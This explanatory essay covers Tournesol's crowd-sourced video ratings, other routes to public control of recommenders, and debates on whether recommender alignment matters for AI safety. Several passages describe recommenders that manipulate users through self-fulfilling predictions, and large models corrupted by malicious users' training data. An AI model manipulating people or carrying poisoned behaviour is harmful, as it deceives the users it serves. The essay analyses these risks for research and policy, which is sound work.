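Even a perfectly representative set of scores would not settle what YouTube should optimise, and the project has left that question open. Adding up the criteria could go wrong because they don't all matter in the same way. According to the white paper, a fairly reliable video is far better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video isn't far better than a fairly reliable one. In 2021, the site had more than 50 videos that no other video beat on all ten criteria, so the ranking depended heavily on the weight given to each criterion.

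Limited coverage is a bigger obstacle. Contributors mostly judge videos they already think worth recommending, so the data are better for separating good videos from excellent ones than for spotting bad ones. A platform would also need scores for the vast number of videos that nobody on Tournesol has seen. The Tournesol paper suggests that software could eventually predict these scores from a video's channel, description or captions. But the predictions would be another stand-in for what people value, and creators would learn which captions earned a high score, so Goodhart's law would apply to Tournesol too. The scores would also have to allow for personal taste, since a video that deserves a wide audience may still be wrong for a particular viewer.

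All this assumes that platforms would cooperate. Hoang told VentureBeat that persuading large companies to use the scores would be "a huge challenge", even after Tournesol had shown that it could identify the best content.

### Other routes to public control

Community Notes has had much more success in getting platforms to adopt it. On X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. Meta began using a similar system in the United States in 2025. Like Solidago, Community Notes favors consensus, but it copes better when most raters are like-minded. If nine tenths of Tournesol's voting weight belongs to like-minded people, a video they all love can score highly even if everyone else hates it, whereas a note would need support from both groups. But Community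 Notes has a much narrower purpose, since it adds information to posts people are already seeing and doesn't choose which posts to promote.

Governments can regulate recommenders directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In its preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, the European Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as the recommender, according to Hoang. Under a provisional version of a French bill on children's use of social networks, a platform could be liable as a publisher for whatever its recommender highlights. Unlike Tournesol, governments can compel companies to act, but a ban on addictive design still lets the platform choose the recommender's new objective.

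Users could also choose their own recommenders. NGI's *YouChoose* describes a browser extension that lets people label YouTube videos as clickbait or time well spent and trains a filter on those labels. A European internet programme supported its development. The social network Bluesky lets people choose feeds that others have built.

In *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (2024), Anne Alombert, a philosopher and member of France's National Digital Council, wants to extend this choice to the largest platforms. She cites Tournesol as evidence that citizens can run a recommender, but she would prefer many recommenders to one. Newspapers, universities, political parties and groups of jazz lovers could each offer their own, and people would pick one as they now pick between the conservative *Le Figaro* and the left-wing *L'Humanité*. The law would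 require platforms to open their services to these groups, possibly for payment, just as France Télécom had to open its copper telephone lines to competitors.

Under this plan, Tournesol would not have to persuade YouTube, and its unrepresentative membership would matter less if people could use other recommenders. The plan would not fully answer Hoang's point that everyone has a stake in what others watch, because someone who enjoys conspiracy theories could choose a recommender that supplies them. Alombert expects people to be more critical of what they see if they know who is recommending a video and why. Alombert also wants governments to penalise exploitative recommenders and support those that serve the public interest, which would require someone to decide which recommenders belong in each group.

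## How does this view fit with the rest of AI safety?

Many AI safety researchers worry mainly about future machines that could escape human control, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do most of the intellectual work people can. To them, software that picks videos can seem like a distraction. Hoang has argued otherwise on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

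People in this debate often treat four claims as one: that anyone who fears AGI should already fear recommenders, that YouTube's algorithm could itself become an AGI, that recommenders are a good place to practise alignment, and that bad recommenders make other catastrophes more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because YouTube's algorithm could be a good place to practise alignment even if it never becomes an AGI, for example. Faucon's name is not on the forum posts that make these claims, but the white paper he co-wrote, *Tournesol*, lists existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, as a concern.

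### Should people who fear AGI fear recommenders?

The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI's ability and its goals are independent, so a very capable machine could pursue a trivial goal. The usual example is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys humanity along the way. Hoang, who posts as len.hoang.lnh, applied the thesis to YouTube some time after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. He argued that a powerful maximiser isn't safe just because its goal is silly, so nobody should assume a recommender is safe because it only tries to keep people watching. He thought recommenders were the most sophisticated maximisers, since companies had put far more money and computing power into them than into GPT-3.

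But the thesis doesn't establish how capable a particular machine is. The paperclip machine is dangerous because it can make plans, acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. A recommender can have a bad goal and an enormous budget without being able to do any of this. In a separate comment, Hoang made the weaker claim that people shouldn't judge an algorithm's ability by how simple its task is, and that nothing in principle prevents a recommender from becoming an AGI. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how likely a recommender is to become one.

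*Spooky recommendation system scaling*, a forum post, similarly argues that ranking models are "far more ruthlessly optimized" than language models and that people can't read their inputs and outputs. If so, Goodhart's law is a serious concern for ranking models, but it doesn't follow that they could threaten human survival.

By late 2026 the most capable AI systems were based on language models, not recommenders. Someone who follows Hoang's advice to worry about the most powerful optimisers already in use would now start with chatbots and the agents built on them.

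### Could YouTube's algorithm become an AGI?

Hoang also thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching the level of AGI within about ten years, according to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post that appeared on the forum LessWrong by February 2021. The post gives a lower probability but offers three reasons to take the prediction seriously. Better recommendations earn Google money. The algorithm can learn from everything on YouTube, where users upload 500 hours of video a minute. And if AGI only requires a bigger model, Google can afford to build one.

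The post compares such an algorithm to Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that learns to make its own predictions come true. A recommender could show millions of people a video saying that a company's shares are about to fall. If enough of them sold, the shares would fall and the video would look accurate. A single recommendation has little influence, but YouTube has about two billion users, so the combined effect could be large.

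One commenter thought the computing would cost too much. GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An AGI that cost a thousand times as much to run would cost 6 cents per token, while a YouTuber earned only 1 to 3 cents per ad view. The post's author replied that YouTube's own income was the relevant figure. The commenter guessed that this was at most a few times higher, and estimated that making the model 100 times bigger would be profitable only if revenue rose about thirtyfold. Advertisers would be unlikely to pay that much more unless viewers bought far more of their products.

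Even the commenter wasn't sure about this, because GPT-3 was about 100 times bigger than GPT-2 and much better. Computing has become far cheaper since then, so the original prices are weak evidence. The commenter's other objection has held up better. It was that YouTube wasn't trying to build an AGI, and that a rich company that was trying would probably get there first.

Another commenter doubted that YouTube's training would reward manipulation. A model scored on how well it predicts past data can't raise its score through self-fulfilling predictions, because that data is already fixed. The post's author agreed that the danger was greater with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Tournesol's wiki cited a paper about a recommender that researchers had tried on YouTube. The post's author took this as evidence that YouTube would eventually use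 reinforcement learning, though outsiders couldn't tell whether it already did.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation showed that a recommender can also change people without being rewarded for it. This is a good reason to check recommenders for manipulation, but it does not make them more likely to become AGIs.

Hoang's ten-year forecast runs until about 2031, so it could still come true, but that now looks unlikely. YouTube might build a very capable recommender on top of a language model, but then the general ability would have come from the language model, and recommendation would be one of its uses.

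### A practice ground for alignment

Recommenders could help alignment research even if they never become much more capable. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (May 2019), Vendrov and Nixon pointed out that aligning recommenders overlaps with aligning AGI. In both cases, researchers need to use limited feedback to learn what people want, explain the system's choices to them, and keep it working when someone tries to manipulate it. Intelligence agencies and marketing companies already attack the big recommenders, so engineers would soon find out whether a defence worked, which they can't do with an AGI that doesn't exist yet.

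Vendrov and Nixon estimated that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the AGI alignment problem, though they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that their numbers meant anything.

Vendrov and Nixon thought the most serious objection was that the work would happen anyway. Once somebody showed that an aligned recommender was practical and profitable, technology companies would invest heavily in it, so outside researchers could only make that happen sooner. They guessed that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring it forward by three years. More than seven years later, regulators are still accusing TikTok of addictive design, which suggests that companies won't solve the problem as readily as the objection assumes, and that Vendrov and Nixon were too optimistic about the market.

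Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger objection in the comments. He argued that someone whose main concern is AGI should do whatever helps most with AGI, and that this probably isn't work on recommenders, especially as the two kinds of work need many of the same skills. He also thought the hard part of alignment concerned systems that deliberately plan in new situations. Vendrov replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could carry out new sequences of actions, but Shah thought most such systems were better understood as repeating whatever had worked before.

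Shah gave examples of how a well-meant change could backfire. In one, a company might collect thousands of considered judgements about what people should watch, but from people who look down on mindless fun. Its recommender would then serve people who want mindless fun badly. Tournesol faces this problem too, because its membership is small and unrepresentative. A Netflix engineer raised the more basic difficulty that nobody had explained how to measure alignment, so the engineer couldn't tell whether a change was an improvement.

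Vendrov and Nixon worried that success in aligning recommenders could also be risky, because people who came to trust them might hand more decisions to AI even if the same methods failed on more capable systems.

Hoang thought Vendrov and Nixon had made the problem sound too easy, because a recommender's designers are working against creators who adapt to every change. He suggested that aligning recommenders might be harder than aligning AGI, since researchers would have to find the right objective without an AGI to help them. He considered this a good reason to practise on recommenders, and he wanted people to practise politics as well as engineering. Safety researchers may have to persuade a large company to align its AGI, just as Tournesol has to persuade YouTube, though they tend to imagine that they will design the AGI themselves.

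That political practice is still useful. For technical work, though, researchers now mostly practise on language models. These are closer to the systems that worry safety researchers, and outsiders can experiment on published models, while YouTube's algorithm remains private. Recommenders are still a good place to study how to combine the judgements of people who disagree, or what a system does to its users over months. The idea also still has supporters. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a design sketch from Forethought, a research organisation, for recommenders that would show people what they would be glad to have seen days or weeks later.

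### Do bad recommenders make other catastrophes more likely?

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one. Hoang argued that recommenders are a major risk factor because they distract billions of people from the most pressing problems. If everyone were following a political scandal during a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, governments would find it harder to respond.

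In 2024 another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, with help from Hoang, applied this to AI. The writer argued that bad recommenders leave the public poorly informed, and that the public then elects poorly informed politicians who make disastrous decisions about advanced AI. Bad recommenders may also worsen tensions between countries and so encourage an AI arms race. The writer thought AI safety itself was mute news, because feeds had spread the excitement about ChatGPT much further than the warnings.

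Each step in this argument is plausible, but doubt about any one of them weakens the conclusion. The experiments on polarisation found mostly small effects, and the writer conceded that it was hard to show that social media had caused democracies to decline. It is also unclear whether better-informed voters would choose safer AI policies, since informed people disagree about those policies.

Timing is another difficulty, because better feeds would need years to improve public debate. The writer recommended the work mainly to people who expected advanced AI to be more than ten years away, and AI has advanced so quickly since 2024 that fewer people can count on having that long. The writer also argued that even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% has reason to improve society for the 80% chance that it doesn't happen, and this argument doesn't depend on timing.

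AI risk is no longer mute news. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned in September 2026 that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. A viral resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, triggered this. Feeds can evidently spread warnings about AI. But Axios called the result an "online panic", and a feed that spreads a warning because it is frightening may not spread the calmer discussion that should follow.

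### From recommenders to chatbots

The founders were thinking about chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In *Tournesol*, Faucon and his co-authors noted that more than 600 million people used Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. They hoped Tournesol's data would eventually help produce "ethical language models", which would consistently write things that were beneficial to communicate. They said it was a very open question how to build one.

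Hoang took the argument further with El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), which Faucon did not co-author. They argue that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. The most accurate models memorise huge amounts of text, much of it written by unverified internet users. These users differ greatly, so a malicious one is hard to spot.

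The mathematics concerns averages. An algorithm trains a model by repeatedly averaging the changes that different users' data imply for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Suppose most users' data imply no change, while the data from two small groups of equal size imply opposite changes. One group is honest and the other is malicious, but the algorithm has no way to distinguish them. The correct average depends on which group is honest, so whatever the algorithm does, it will be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

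The possible error grows with the share of malicious users and with how much honest users differ, which can be greater in a larger model. In a model with a trillion parameters, honest users might differ by a distance of about a million. If one user in a thousand is malicious, no algorithm can then guarantee an error smaller than about 1,000, a thousandth of that distance.

This argument is sound as a case against guarantees, but it is weaker evidence about how chatbots behave. It describes a worst case, and it measures how far the parameters are from where they should be, though parameters can sometimes change a lot without changing a chatbot's answers much. Developers also train chatbots further on smaller, more carefully chosen data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that this seems to reduce harm but object that it offers little guarantee against bad behaviour when a user asks something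 unexpected.

They called for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and sale of such models. They wanted regulators to presume that a model breaks the law until its developer proves otherwise to an independent agency, as makers of aircraft and medicines must do. People who fear superintelligence have also called for pauses on AI, but the paper is mainly about privacy, disinformation and manipulated data. More than a billion people now use AI, so the risks the paper describes affect far more people than when it first appeared.

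Like the white paper, it calls for a large, secure database of human judgements, and it cites Tournesol as a start. Tournesol's existing data would be of limited use to a chatbot, however, because a high score for a video about vaccines doesn't show how to answer a frightened parent's question. The method transfers better, since chatbot developers already ask people which of two answers they prefer and train models on the results. Tournesol's contribution would be to let the public take part and to defend the vote against fake accounts.

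### Which risks should come first?

In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020), Hoang complained of "a sort of contempt for short-term agendas" among effective altruists. He called aligning existing algorithms today's greatest priority, but said he cared about it so much because he saw it as the best route to aligning AGI. He argued that scientists, engineers and politicians who would dismiss talk of AGI might agree to work on YouTube, and that their experience would be useful later. A commenter replied that the work was plausibly worthwhile for this reason, but that Hoang hadn't shown it was better than other work. Hoang admitted that its impact was very hard to quantify and pointed to the Facebook experiment, whose effects were tiny.

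Others think existential risk already gets too much attention, including AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms. Its *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 dealt with proven harms and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted the language of existential risk and then praised voluntary rules for AI companies. AlgorithmWatch sees this as a success for the industry. The timing suggests that concern about extinction led to the softer approach, but doesn't prove it.

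Hoang and El-Mhamdi share views with both camps. They take existential risk seriously, but they distrust the large AI companies as much as AlgorithmWatch does, and the paper on large models compares industry influence over AI research to the tobacco industry's campaigns. The compulsory certification they propose could also serve both camps, because an agency that could keep unsafe models off the market could test for privacy leaks as well as dangerous abilities. The two camps would still compete for researchers and money.
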